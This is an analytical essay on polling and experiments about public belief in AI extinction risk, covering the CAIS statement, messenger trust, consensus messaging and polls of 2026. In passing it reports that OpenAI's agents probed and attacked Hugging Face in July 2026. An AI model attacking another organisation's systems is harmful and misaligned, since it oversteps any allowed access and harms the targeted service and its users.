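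In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Andrew Ng objects to organisations that survey the public to find whichever message will turn it against AI. He cites a large study by a British group, probably the Social Change Lab, and expects a flood of arguments about warfare and the environment because those tested well. He thinks the resulting fear could lead to bad laws, as he believes fear of nuclear power did. He deeply disagrees with people who sincerely fear extinction, but says he respects their honesty.

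Trippenbach and colleagues could answer that jobs and children are real concerns and that it is not dishonest to start with what people care about. A harder problem for them is that public pressure may produce only the policies people asked for. A law that protects workers from layoffs would not make a powerful model easier to control. They are betting that once AI matters to voters, governments will deal with its other dangers as well. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. The campaign that followed the death of Molly Russell, a girl to whom Instagram's algorithm had shown harmful content, led to a law covering far more than such content. However, moving from layoffs to superintelligence is a much bigger step than moving from harmful posts to online platforms in general.

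## Reactions to the comparison and to those who make it

Pollsters have asked several groups whether they agree with the CAIS statement, which puts extinction risk from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. In every poll with both figures published, more people agreed than disagreed. The share who agreed ranged from about 40% of Harvard undergraduates to about 80% of Australian adults, both surveyed in early 2024.

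Rethink Priorities ran the earliest of these polls on 2 and 3 June 2023, three days after the statement appeared. In *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, Elsey and Moss (2023) estimate from 2,407 responses that 59% of American adults agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. They also asked whether people supported or opposed it and found similar results, with 58% in support and 22% opposed.

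The AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* found 70% agreement among the 1,001 American voters YouGov questioned in July 2023. The institute campaigns for AI regulation. Its press release gives inconsistent figures, 83% and 86%, for the share of voters who believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe.

In October 2023, the polling company Deltapoll put the statement to about 1,100 people in each of nine countries for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*. The British government's summary quotes the statement without the words "from AI", probably by mistake. Harvard students were among the least convinced. In the *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), about 40% of the 273 students who passed a reading check agreed.

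| Poll | Date | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsey and Moss, US adults | June 2023 | 59% | 26% |
| AI Policy Institute, US voters | July 2023 | 70% | Not in the press release |
| Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, nine countries | October 2023 | 40% (Germany) to 56% (South Korea) | 13% at most |
| Hirabayashi and colleagues, Harvard undergraduates | April 2024 | About 40% | Not stated in the text |

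Germany looks like the most sceptical of the nine countries, but at least 47% of Germans neither agreed nor disagreed. Among those who took a side, at least three agreed for every one who disagreed, compared with 2.3 to one in Rethink Priorities' American poll. Public First's *AI Safety* reports a British poll in which 48% agreed and 12% disagreed, or four to one. The United States was also among the nine countries, so at most 13% of Americans disagreed in October, half the share that Rethink Priorities found in June. Opinion probably didn't change that much in four months. The polls used different panels, and perhaps different answer options, which can easily affect how many people take a side.

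Age may explain part of the Harvard result, since 18- to 24-year-olds were also the most likely to disagree in Rethink Priorities' poll, though a majority of them still supported the statement. The 98 Harvard students who had taken a computer science class on AI were more likely to agree than the 175 who hadn't. They may have learned something that worried them, or students who were already worried may be more likely to choose such classes. The survey also asked students to describe their biggest concerns about generative AI in their own words. Of the 134 answers the researchers sorted, 44 were about job loss and only nine were about extinction, so many students evidently thought extinction risk should be a priority even though it wasn't one of their biggest concerns.

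AI Impacts, a research group that collects surveys about AI, notes that most people agree with the CAIS statement but rate AI as unimportant compared with other threats. Agreeing with the statement is easy because people don't have to say which other priority should get less money.

### Objections to the comparison

Rethink Priorities later asked a new sample of 1,101 Americans to explain their answers. In the resulting report, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Lance Bush and David Moss sorted the explanations of the 342 people who disagreed, sometimes putting one explanation under several headings.

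The most common objection, given by 36% of them (about 123 people, or 11% of the whole sample), was that other priorities mattered more. Another 23.4% said that AI would not cause extinction, and 21.6% that it was not a threat yet. One person in the last group remembered writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later". Others said that people would stay in control of AI (8.8%) or pointed to its benefits (8.8%). Only 2.9% dismissed the danger as science fiction.

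Many of the people who preferred other priorities objected to the comparison directly. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad." Others thought it unfair or extreme to put AI on the same level as a pandemic. Moss therefore suggested that comparing AI with other major threats might provoke a backlash, either because people care deeply about those threats or because they find the comparison hard to believe.

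These answers suggest that the comparison did harm, but they don't prove it. Everyone in the sample read the statement with the comparison, so nobody knows how they would have reacted to a version without it. Suppose that 550 people in 1,000 would agree that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, and that adding pandemics and nuclear war persuades 90 others but puts off 50 of the original 550. Agreement rises to 590, but a researcher who reads only the explanations of people who disagree will find the 50 complaining about the comparison and no sign of the 90. Bush and Moss did not formally analyse the explanations of people who agreed.

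People are also unreliable about their own reasons. Someone who already found AI risk silly might object to the mention of nuclear war because that is easiest, and would have found another objection if the statement hadn't mentioned it. Many of the 123 named climate change, which the statement leaves out, so removing pandemics and nuclear war might not have satisfied them. The words "global priority" alone may make people think of other priorities.

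The comparison could make people more worried about AI even if it lowers agreement with the statement. Someone might reject the comparison to nuclear war as exaggerated but still conclude that AI is more dangerous than they had thought. Moss made a similar point, adding that people could reject the comparison and still support action to reduce the risk. He also noted that "alongside" is ambiguous. Some readers will take it to mean that AI is as important as nuclear war, others that it is roughly in the same class, and others only that it should be one of the risks a government works on.

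Moss called for an experiment to settle the matter, but nobody appears to have published one that removes or swaps the comparison. Such an experiment would be easy to run. Researchers could randomly assign people to read the original statement, a version without its last nine words or so, or a version with climate change in place of nuclear war, and then ask everyone the same questions about AI. Agreement with the statement would be a poor main measure, because the groups would be agreeing with different claims. Detecting a 5-point difference in support for some policy would take roughly 1,500 people per version. At the £0.60 that Rethink Priorities paid each participant in June 2023, two versions would cost under £2,000 before the recruitment website's fees.

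Climate change would be worth including because people disagree about how mentioning it would affect readers. In the online discussion of Moss's results, one commenter said its absence was probably the biggest problem with the statement, since readers on the left might think the signatories were ignoring it. Another expected that mentioning it would annoy both people on the right who dislike the subject and people on the left who would feel that AI was diminishing it, but admitted that everyone was mostly guessing. Among the people who disagreed with the statement, 43.3% of the younger half said that other priorities mattered more, compared with 27.8% of the older half. The two halves were split at only about age 30, and Moss had not predicted the difference, so it needs confirming in a larger sample.

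Some people object to the comparison for reasons unrelated to the size of the risk. In *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments from debates about AI, one speaker rejects the nuclear analogy because it implies a fatalistic outlook. That seems to misread history, since governments responded to nuclear weapons with treaties and inspections as well as despair. The catalogue also includes the claim that extinction by AI would be less bad than extinction by a biological disaster, because the latter would leave Earth too little time to produce anything as meaningful again. Few members of the public are likely to reason this way, but people who agree on the probability of extinction can still disagree about which cause is worse.

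### The messenger

A listener who can't judge a comparison may instead judge the person who makes it. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (2025), Walter, Ophir and colleagues compared how Americans see AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. They used a 13-item scale covering credibility, caution, bias, the correction of mistakes, and benefits to society, with each item scored from 1 to 5 and higher scores more favourable. The samples were national panels of 1,538 to 1,716 adults.

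| Item | Climate scientists, 2023 | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.83 | 3.65 | 3.91 |
| Trustworthy | 3.62 | 2.97 | 3.56 |
| Share my values | 3.31 | 2.67 | 3.19 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.99 | 2.33 | 2.85 |
| Benefit the country | 3.50 | 3.37 | 3.87 |
| Benefit people like me | 3.29 | 3.34 | 3.88 |

Americans rated AI scientists as almost as competent as climate scientists, but much less trustworthy and less likely to share their values. Walter and colleagues emphasise the very low score for unintended consequences, but the gap in trustworthiness is about as large and matters more to anyone who wants AI scientists to deliver a warning.

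The survey's low scores for AI scientists don't show that people disbelieve their warnings of danger. Someone who accepts Hinton's warnings will probably agree that AI research has unintended consequences, and will therefore give AI scientists a low score on that item. The same person might also hesitate to trust the scientists who keep building the technology. The survey didn't ask people to distinguish between university researchers, company engineers and company heads, or between scientists who warn about AI and those who promote it.

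Americans' opinions of AI scientists depend much less on politics than their opinions of climate scientists do. Liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did in 2023. For AI scientists, the difference was 0.48 points in 2024 and 0.28 in 2025. An AI scientist's warning may therefore get less goodwill at first than a climate scientist's, but also less automatic opposition from one party. This could change quickly if one party adopts the cause.

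The average ratings of AI scientists barely changed between February 2024 and February 2025, although more Americans had begun using AI. Walter and colleagues take this as a sign that the negative view is more than a passing panic about a new technology, but one year is a short time in which to rule out such a panic.

These ratings show how people regard a group of scientists, but only an experiment can show whether a name on a warning changes its effect. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), a paper from an economics institute in Bonn, reports one with 2,142 Americans. Some people read that AI could save energy in buildings, others read that it could use as much electricity as a whole country, and a control group read nothing. Each text came in two versions, one attributed to scientific research and the other to a news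 article.

The content of the texts greatly affected people's views of AI's environmental impact, but the source made almost no difference. On a scale from −100 to 100, the critical text lowered ratings by 28.4 points when it came from a scientist and 30.4 points when it came from the news. The favourable text raised them by about 20 points with either source.

The source had a statistically significant effect on only one outcome, people's interest in an AI-enabled fridge (p = 0.036). The experiment had about fourteen outcomes, and if they were independent, chance would produce at least one significant result about half the time. According to one line in the paper's discussion, the messenger generally did matter, but this contradicts the results and the abstract, so the line is probably missing a "not".

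The experiment is weak evidence about warnings of catastrophe. The two versions of each text differed by only a few words, and the news article reported scientific research, so both of its versions had some scientific authority. Neither source had an obvious stake in the outcome. People may also rely more on the source when they can't check the claim, and a forecast of extinction can't be checked the way a figure for AI's electricity use can. The result does make it less likely that replacing "scientists say" with "reports say" would greatly change the effect of an ordinary warning, but it is very little evidence about the effect of replacing a professor with the head of OpenAI.

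The reading experiment in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* came closer to the right subject. Its texts included Stuart Russell's summary of fears about alignment, a warning about several technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The baseline was a *WIRED* article that avoided the subject of existential risk. But the texts differed in their arguments as well as their authors, so the experiment can't show how much of any effect comes from Russell's reputation. To measure that, researchers would need to give people the same text under different names.

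Moss also discussed whether it matters that so many of the people warning about AI are, in one commenter's words, "nerdy white men". He thought the idea worth testing, but pointed out that women were more supportive than men of regulating AI and pausing research in Rethink Priorities' surveys. If women were ignoring the warnings because men delivered them, one would expect women to be less supportive, unless they had other reasons to be more cautious. *Why They Disagree* records a harsher theory from one speaker, that talk of existential risk expresses men's anxiety about losing status. The surveys don't refute this theory, because they measured the views of the audience and not of the people giving the warnings, but no evidence in the catalogue supports it either.

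### The charge of self-interest

Many critics think the heads of AI companies warn about extinction because it is good for business. The *Nature* editorial of June 2023 argued that the image of an all-powerful machine attracts investment, encourages countries to race one another and weakens the case for regulating companies. It also complained that such warnings let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Hanna and Bender argued in *Scientific American* that corporate laboratories talk about existential risk to draw regulators' attention towards imaginary scenarios and away from harms such as wrongful arrests.

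In October 2023, Ng and LeCun made a different accusation, that large companies were using fear of AI to obtain rules that would hold back their competitors, especially developers of open models. For example, if a government required every developer to hold a licence and complying cost $10 million a year, this would hardly affect a company with billions in revenue but would force a start-up with $5 million in the bank to close. Altman had asked the US Senate for a licensing agency two weeks before he signed the CAIS statement, which made this suspicion easy to believe.

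The two accusations don't fit together well. If warnings of extinction weaken the case for regulation, they are a bad way to get regulation that hurts rivals. A company could want strict rules for others and loose ones for itself, but to show this, a critic needs to point to the particular rules it asked for and not just to its warning.

The main reply is that many people who warn about AI don't run AI companies. Bengio is a university professor, Hinton left Google before he spoke out, and the CAIS signatories included philosophers and pandemic scientists. Coxon gave up his job. Some of these people may have other interests, such as research funding, book sales or attention, but none of them gains from a licensing scheme the way OpenAI might. Even if every company head were a cynic, that would not explain these people's warnings.

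Some company heads also held these views before they had much to gain from them. In February 2015, about ten months before OpenAI was founded, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He was then running a firm that invested in start-ups, so he had a financial interest in technology, but he had no AI laboratory to promote. This makes it less likely that he invented the fear as advertising, though he could have found it useful later.

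People in the industry have also asked for limits on their own work. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" wanted tools for slowing AI down, and Amodei has since argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models. A sceptic can answer that an agreement among the leading companies to slow down would protect their lead, and that the employees' letter asked for nothing that would immediately cost them money. Both objections are fair, but the employees asked for the means to stop work on which their salaries depend, so promotion seems an unlikely motive for their letter.

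Self-interest can also explain why people play the danger down. When LeCun accused his rivals of trying to capture regulation, he worked for Meta, which was releasing open models that strict rules might have restricted. Delangue's company hosts such models. In the small survey reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, experts in industry were slightly more likely than academics to say that catastrophic risks were overstated. If the warnings were mainly a sales technique, one might expect the industry experts to be more alarmed. However, most of the experts were not company heads, and an ordinary engineer has less reason than a chief executive to think about investors or licences.

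Researchers can test the idea that fear works as advertising. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, reading about AI's electricity use lowered people's stated intention to use chatbots by 9.3 points on the 200-point scale, while reading about its environmental benefits raised their willingness to buy a subscription by 8 points. These results seem to count against the idea, but reading about electricity use doesn't make a product sound powerful, as a warning that it could end humanity does, and investors may react differently from customers. A better test would show investors the same company profile with and without a warning from its founder.

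It would be more informative to look at whether a company supports rules that would hurt its own business. A flat licence fee falls hardest on small developers, so a large company might support one out of either sincere concern or self-interest. A binding limit on the largest training runs would restrict the leading companies, and a company that lobbied for one would be harder to accuse of hype. But a limit that kept every company in its current position would benefit whichever was ahead. The most convincing evidence would come from a company that supported the limit while it was behind, or that slowed down before its rivals agreed to. Internal documents would also help. If executives tell their boards and investors that extinction is a serious possibility, they probably believe it, whereas private reassurances would suggest that the public warnings are insincere.

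Someone who warns of a danger can also be both sincere and self-interested, and neither trait shows whether the warning is true. A man who sells smoke alarms profits from people's fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. His motive is a good reason to ask for evidence from someone who doesn't sell alarms. In the case of AI, independent specialists disagree about the risk.

The public is suspicious of the AI industry. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, and Quinnipiac University found that 74% of people had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People may still take the executives' warnings seriously. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 76% of voters believed that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence, so many must have shared the executives' stated fear while distrusting them to deal with it. Some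 may find a warning more credible from an executive because it sounds like an admission. Nobody appears to have tested this by attributing the same warning of catastrophe to a company head, a former employee and an independent scientist.

### Messages about expert agreement

Campaigners who doubt that people trust any single messenger enough can point to the number of experts who agree. For years, climate campaigners have told people that about 97% of climate scientists think humans are causing global warming. In theory, people who learn about this agreement will first correct their view of what scientists think, then become more convinced that climate change is real, then worry more, and finally support action.

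*Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg and colleagues, 2022) combined 43 experiments that told people how far scientists agree about climate change, genetically modified food or vaccination. The messages raised people's estimates of that agreement by about 0.55 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 71st. They raised belief in the scientific facts much less, by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move the same person to about the 55th percentile.

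The effect on support for policy is smaller still. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov and colleagues (2024) tested climate messages on more than 10,000 people. The standard message greatly improved people's knowledge of the consensus and slightly increased their belief in climate change and worry about it, but it did not directly raise support for public action. Adding that most scientists also consider climate change a crisis worked no better. This matters for AI because a warning about extinction is a judgement about how bad things could get, which is closer to calling climate change a crisis than to stating what causes it.

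Nobody seems to have run an equivalent trial for AI. The CAIS statement somewhat resembles a consensus message, since its organisers wanted people to know that many experts shared their concern. But its list of signatories shows only that hundreds of people agree, not how many others were asked or would have refused. Climate researchers can cite surveys of their whole field and reviews of thousands of papers, and they are mostly describing something that has already happened, whereas AI specialists are making a forecast.

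Open dissent could also cancel the effect. In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, van der Linden and colleagues (2017) showed some Americans the 97% figure together with a petition whose organisers claimed that more than 31,000 scientists rejected human-caused warming. The figure alone raised estimates of scientific agreement by about 20 percentage points, but adding the petition removed almost all of that gain. The petition was misleading because few of its signatories were climate scientists. LeCun's rejection of the CAIS statement, however, reflects a real disagreement in the field, so people who hear both have good reason to conclude that the experts are divided.

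An honest message about AI would have to include the division among experts, and its effect could depend on which statistic it used. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, but the median estimate was 5%. A campaigner could accurately quote the first figure and an opponent the second. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that 77% of experts wanted technical researchers to be concerned about catastrophic risks. This sounds the most like a consensus, but agreeing that the risks deserve attention does not mean agreeing that AI is as dangerous as nuclear war.

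## Changes in opinion after warnings

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public lecture at Harvard by Nate Soares, based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Before and after the event, attendees could fill in the same anonymous survey, estimating the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power if nobody did much to restrain the companies developing it.

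Kestin and Soares report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that the median estimate rose from 50% to 70% among the 89 people who answered both times. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change in the median overstates how persuasive the event was. Attendees chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60% or 60–80%, and the paper counted each answer as the midpoint of its range, so a few people crossing a boundary could move the median by 20 points. Of the 89, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 moved up and six moved down.

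People who knew little about the subject moved the most. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about it before.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

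The fall among experts comes from two people, so it could easily be chance. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to appreciate the counterarguments, for instance that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. A simpler explanation for the other eight is that they had already heard Soares's case and had nothing new to react to. Attendees also rated their familiarity only after the event, so someone shaken by the talk may have decided they hadn't known much beforehand.

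These people had chosen to spend an evening hearing about AI and extinction. Before Soares spoke, 93% of them already agreed with the CAIS statement, compared with 70% of American voters in 2023. The same talk might have persuaded a less interested audience less, or it might have persuaded them more, since the newcomers changed their opinions most. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second. If some of them left because they were unconvinced, the results exaggerate the change.

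Attendees could also guess which answer the speaker hoped for. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that anonymity reduces the pressure to give that answer but doesn't remove it. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study. The study had no control group that answered twice without hearing him. This matters less than it would in a study lasting months, because little can have happened elsewhere in an hour. But some of the change may have come from spending that hour among worried people and not from his arguments.

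Kestin and Soares report no follow-up, so nobody knows whether the newcomers still held their higher estimates a week later.

### Articles and videos

The Existential Risk Observatory had earlier tested news articles and videos on people recruited through Prolific, most of whom presumably had no special interest in AI. In 2023 it reported on ten surveys, each of 50 American or Dutch adults. Participants listed events they thought could cause human extinction within the next century and estimated the chance that AI would do so. They then read or watched one item about the danger and answered again.

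Depending on the item, 26% to 64% of participants (40% on average) named AI for the first time or ranked it higher than before. They had not necessarily raised their estimate of the probability. The Observatory measured that separately, and the mean estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

Naming AI is a weak sign of persuasion, because participants had just finished an item about it, which probably brought AI to mind whether or not it persuaded them. The method of counting also favoured a positive result, because a participant who moved AI up the list counted as a success, while one who moved it down counted as no effect. If 30% of people would change AI's place on a second attempt for no particular reason, half of them upwards, the item would appear to have worked on 15% of people without persuading anyone. The change in the mean estimate doesn't have this problem, since falls cancel out rises,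 but it could still include people who gave the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

With only 50 people per survey, some items would seem to do better than others by luck. If every item had worked on 40% of people, the ten results would typically have spanned about 20 percentage points. They spanned 38, so some items probably were more effective. Videos raised the mean estimate by 4.8 points more than articles did. One commenter on the study credited Stephen Hawking's reputation for the success of a CNN clip, while another thought its main speaker, James Barrat, was very good at presenting. The items differed in too many ways for the study to show which commenter was right.

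The Observatory did not check how long the effect lasted. It cited earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted, which would leave a rise of just over 3 points. Another commenter warned that the results may not apply to Americans in general, because Prolific's users are unusually liberal and well educated.

Both studies suggest that people raise their estimates right after hearing a warning. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi and by Johanna, which had control groups, are consistent with this. None of the four studies shows that the increase lasts.

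### National trends

If warnings had a large and lasting effect on opinion, national polls should show it over the years. Polls from different years are comparable only when the pollster repeats the question, since a change of wording can easily shift results by 20 or 30 points. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on opinion about AI is rare because most surveys cover a single point in time.

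A few survey series exist for the United States. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) began asking people how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. The Existential Risk Observatory asks people to list three possible causes of human extinction and counts how many mention AI. Rethink Priorities asks how much people worry about AI's impact on their lives and on society. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, and Gallup (2026) reports how many people think AI does more harm than good.

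| Series | What it counts | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (April 2023), 43% (November 2023), 36% (late 2024) |
| Existential Risk Observatory | Name AI without prompting | 7% (December 2022), 12% (April 2023), 15% (April 2024), 24% (latest) |
| Rethink Priorities | Worry little or not at all | 72% (April 2023), 56% (February–April 2025) |
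| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025), 52% (June 2026) |
| Gallup | More harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |

The CAIS statement appeared between YouGov's first two readings, and concern was slightly lower after it than before. By the end of 2024 concern had fallen further, to the 36% that MarketingProfs reports. So the most famous warning did not produce a lasting rise in concern about extinction, though it may have produced a brief one that had faded by November, or slowed a fall that was already under way. The April reading also followed a warning, since YouGov took it less than two weeks after the open letter calling for a six-month pause. YouGov found that concern rose again between March and June 2025.

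The Observatory's figures rose while YouGov's fell. The Observatory measures salience, whereas YouGov asks about the danger directly. Years of warnings could have made the idea familiar to more people without making the average person more worried about it.

That explanation fits, but the Observatory's data are limited. Each survey had about 300 people, so chance could explain the rise from 12% to 15%, but not the rise from 7% to 24%. The Observatory calls the method rough and does not consider the 24% very meaningful by itself. Some participants gave careless or contradictory answers. Prolific's users may also have changed over the years, or have followed the AI debate more closely than other Americans.

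Rethink Priorities uses larger samples, with about 5,600 people in 2025, and adjusts them to match the population. A randomly chosen American from its 2025 survey would be more worried than one from its April 2023 survey 59% of the time, counting ties as half, where 50% would mean no change. The figure is 57% when 2025 is compared with June 2023, so worry may have risen slightly between April and June 2023, the period in which the CAIS statement appeared. It is only 51% when 2025 is compared with the summer of 2024, so most of the increase came before mid-2024. Rethink Priorities suspected that worry was levelling off as people got used to AI.

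Concern in Pew's series rose 14 points between 2022 and 2023, the only big change in the series. Technologists' warnings first became constant front-page news in that period, but ordinary people also first tried ChatGPT then, and a yearly poll cannot separate the two effects. Because Pew's question is about daily life, people could also have become concerned about schoolwork or jobs without thinking about extinction. Concern then stayed within 2 points of its 2023 level for three years, through several more open letters and resignations.

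By 2026 attitudes had started to worsen again on several measures, before the warnings of that September. Gallup's figure rose by 8 points in a year. In polls by Quinnipiac University (2026), the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, and the share who expected it to do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64%. Marketplace points out that Chapman's survey, in which fears about AI entered the top ten, took place in the spring, before opposition to data centres hardened across both parties. Anyone who compared a poll from 2025 with one from late September 2026 would therefore credit the warnings with some changes that had already happened.

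### The polls of September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, and Dario Amodei published his essay on slowing AI down on 12 September. The polling company Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for *Politico* from 13 to 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, a total of 63%. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none, and concludes that the public is largely "buying what AI leaders are saying".

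CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would misuse them. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting by themselves.

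These figures are all high, but they aren't evidence of a rise after the warnings, because none of the reports gives an earlier reading of the question about human survival or destruction. CBS News and YouGov had run a poll in May, but the report on it, CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), covers jobs, government policy and the motives of AI companies. Comparing different pollsters' questions instead can support almost any conclusion.

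*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll taken three months before the warnings. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers a poll that ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos published a few weeks after the warnings. Reason's *Polls Reveal Americans' Fears About A.I* (2023) includes a Reuters/Ipsos poll from May 2023, two weeks before the CAIS statement.

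| Poll | Date | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, in Reason | May 2023 | AI could threaten the future of civilisation | 61% |
| The Argument, in Jain | May–June 2026 | Extinction because of AI is likely (registered voters) | 27% |
| Politico, in The Express Tribune | September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University | September 2026 | Concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
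| ABC, Post and Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH | October 2026 | High risk of human extinction | 33% |

These polls worded their questions differently, so comparing their results doesn't show how the warnings changed opinion. Comparing the 27% in June with the 63% in September would suggest that the warnings had more than doubled Americans' fear of extinction. Comparing the 61% in May 2023 with the same 63% would suggest that three years of warnings had changed nothing, and comparing September with October would suggest that the panic was over. "Likely" and "high risk" are more demanding answers than "moderate risk", which someone can choose while still thinking that extinction probably won't happen.

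In the one question that Quinnipiac repeated, 53% of Americans said in September that they expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. This is some evidence that the summer and the warnings had not made people more negative about AI in general. It does not show that the warnings failed, because they were about catastrophe, and someone can become much more afraid of losing control of AI while still finding it helpful for writing emails.

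In Politico's poll, 50% of Americans thought that AI leaders who said the technology could kill humanity believed it, while 26% thought they were marketing their products. Quinnipiac found that Americans widely distrust these leaders, so many people must think they are sincere without trusting them. However, people who were already worried about AI were presumably more likely to believe the leaders, so the 50% doesn't show how many people the warnings persuaded.

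The polls show less about whether people made AI a priority. In Jain's poll, taken before the warnings, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction, and 25% of all voters thought so but did not list AI among their two most important issues. The remaining 2% or so were about 7% of those who expected extinction, so that group was almost no more likely to list AI than voters overall, at 6%. If that pattern held through September, even a large increase in fear might not have changed what people wanted from politicians.

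### Other explanations

If fear of extinction did rise between June and late September, the warnings are an obvious possible cause, but several other events in those months could also explain it.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Kommersant's *Politico* (2026) mentions the attack alongside the warnings when it explains why people were alarmed. The attack was still in the news in September. On the day Politico released its poll, The Express Tribune reported that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the main attack. Engagious's focus groups suggest that an account of this incident could persuade people who were unconvinced by the executives' warnings.

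The effects of the attack and the warnings are also hard to separate in principle, because Amodei gave the attack as one of his reasons for writing. If the attack led to his essay and the essay frightened readers, it is partly a matter of definition whether the attack or the warning frightened them. The essay might have had little effect in a year without incidents, and many people might never have heard of the attack if prominent technologists had not kept mentioning it.

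Politics is another possible cause. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, found that concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% among liberals, but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. If the warnings alone had caused the rise, concern would probably have risen at least slightly among conservatives, who read the same headlines. The president calls the warnings a "hoax", which might have kept his supporters calm and made his opponents more worried. The gap seems fairly recent. In June 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI, though Pew asked a milder question.

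Democrats have also become more critical of AI for reasons unrelated to extinction. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) cites an Associated Press poll in which about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025. Data centres had become an issue in the midterm elections. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. Voters who dislike AI because of a nearby data centre may give gloomier answers to every question about it, including one about extinction.

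American politics can't explain everything, though. Public First asked the same questions in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that 55% to 65% of people in those five countries and the United States saw at least a moderate risk. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also reports growing worry in Britain. Both the warnings and the news of the attack had reached these countries, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two better explains the worry.

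Finally, people were using AI more. BetaNews' *Half of Americans think AI is a threat, the other half don't* (2025) reports a Gallup survey in which fewer than a third of adults used generative AI at least weekly. Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* later reported that 53% of voters did. The surveys covered different groups, but a difference this large probably reflects real growth in use.

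Wider use of AI could raise or lower concern about it. In the Gallup survey, 71% of daily users considered AI just another technology that people will learn to use, compared with 35% of people who never used it. But in YouGov's poll of late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, a higher share than average. If using AI reassures people, its spread would have lowered concern in 2026, and the warnings could have had an effect even if a poll showed no change. If using it shows people how capable it has become, the products themselves caused some of the effect that commentators credit to Coxon and Amodei.

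### What a sound test would need

To measure the effect of the next big warning, a pollster would at least need to ask similar samples the same question shortly before and shortly after it. With 2,000 people in each poll, a change of more than about 3 percentage points would be unlikely to come from chance. Several polls before the warning would be better than one, because they would show whether concern was already rising.

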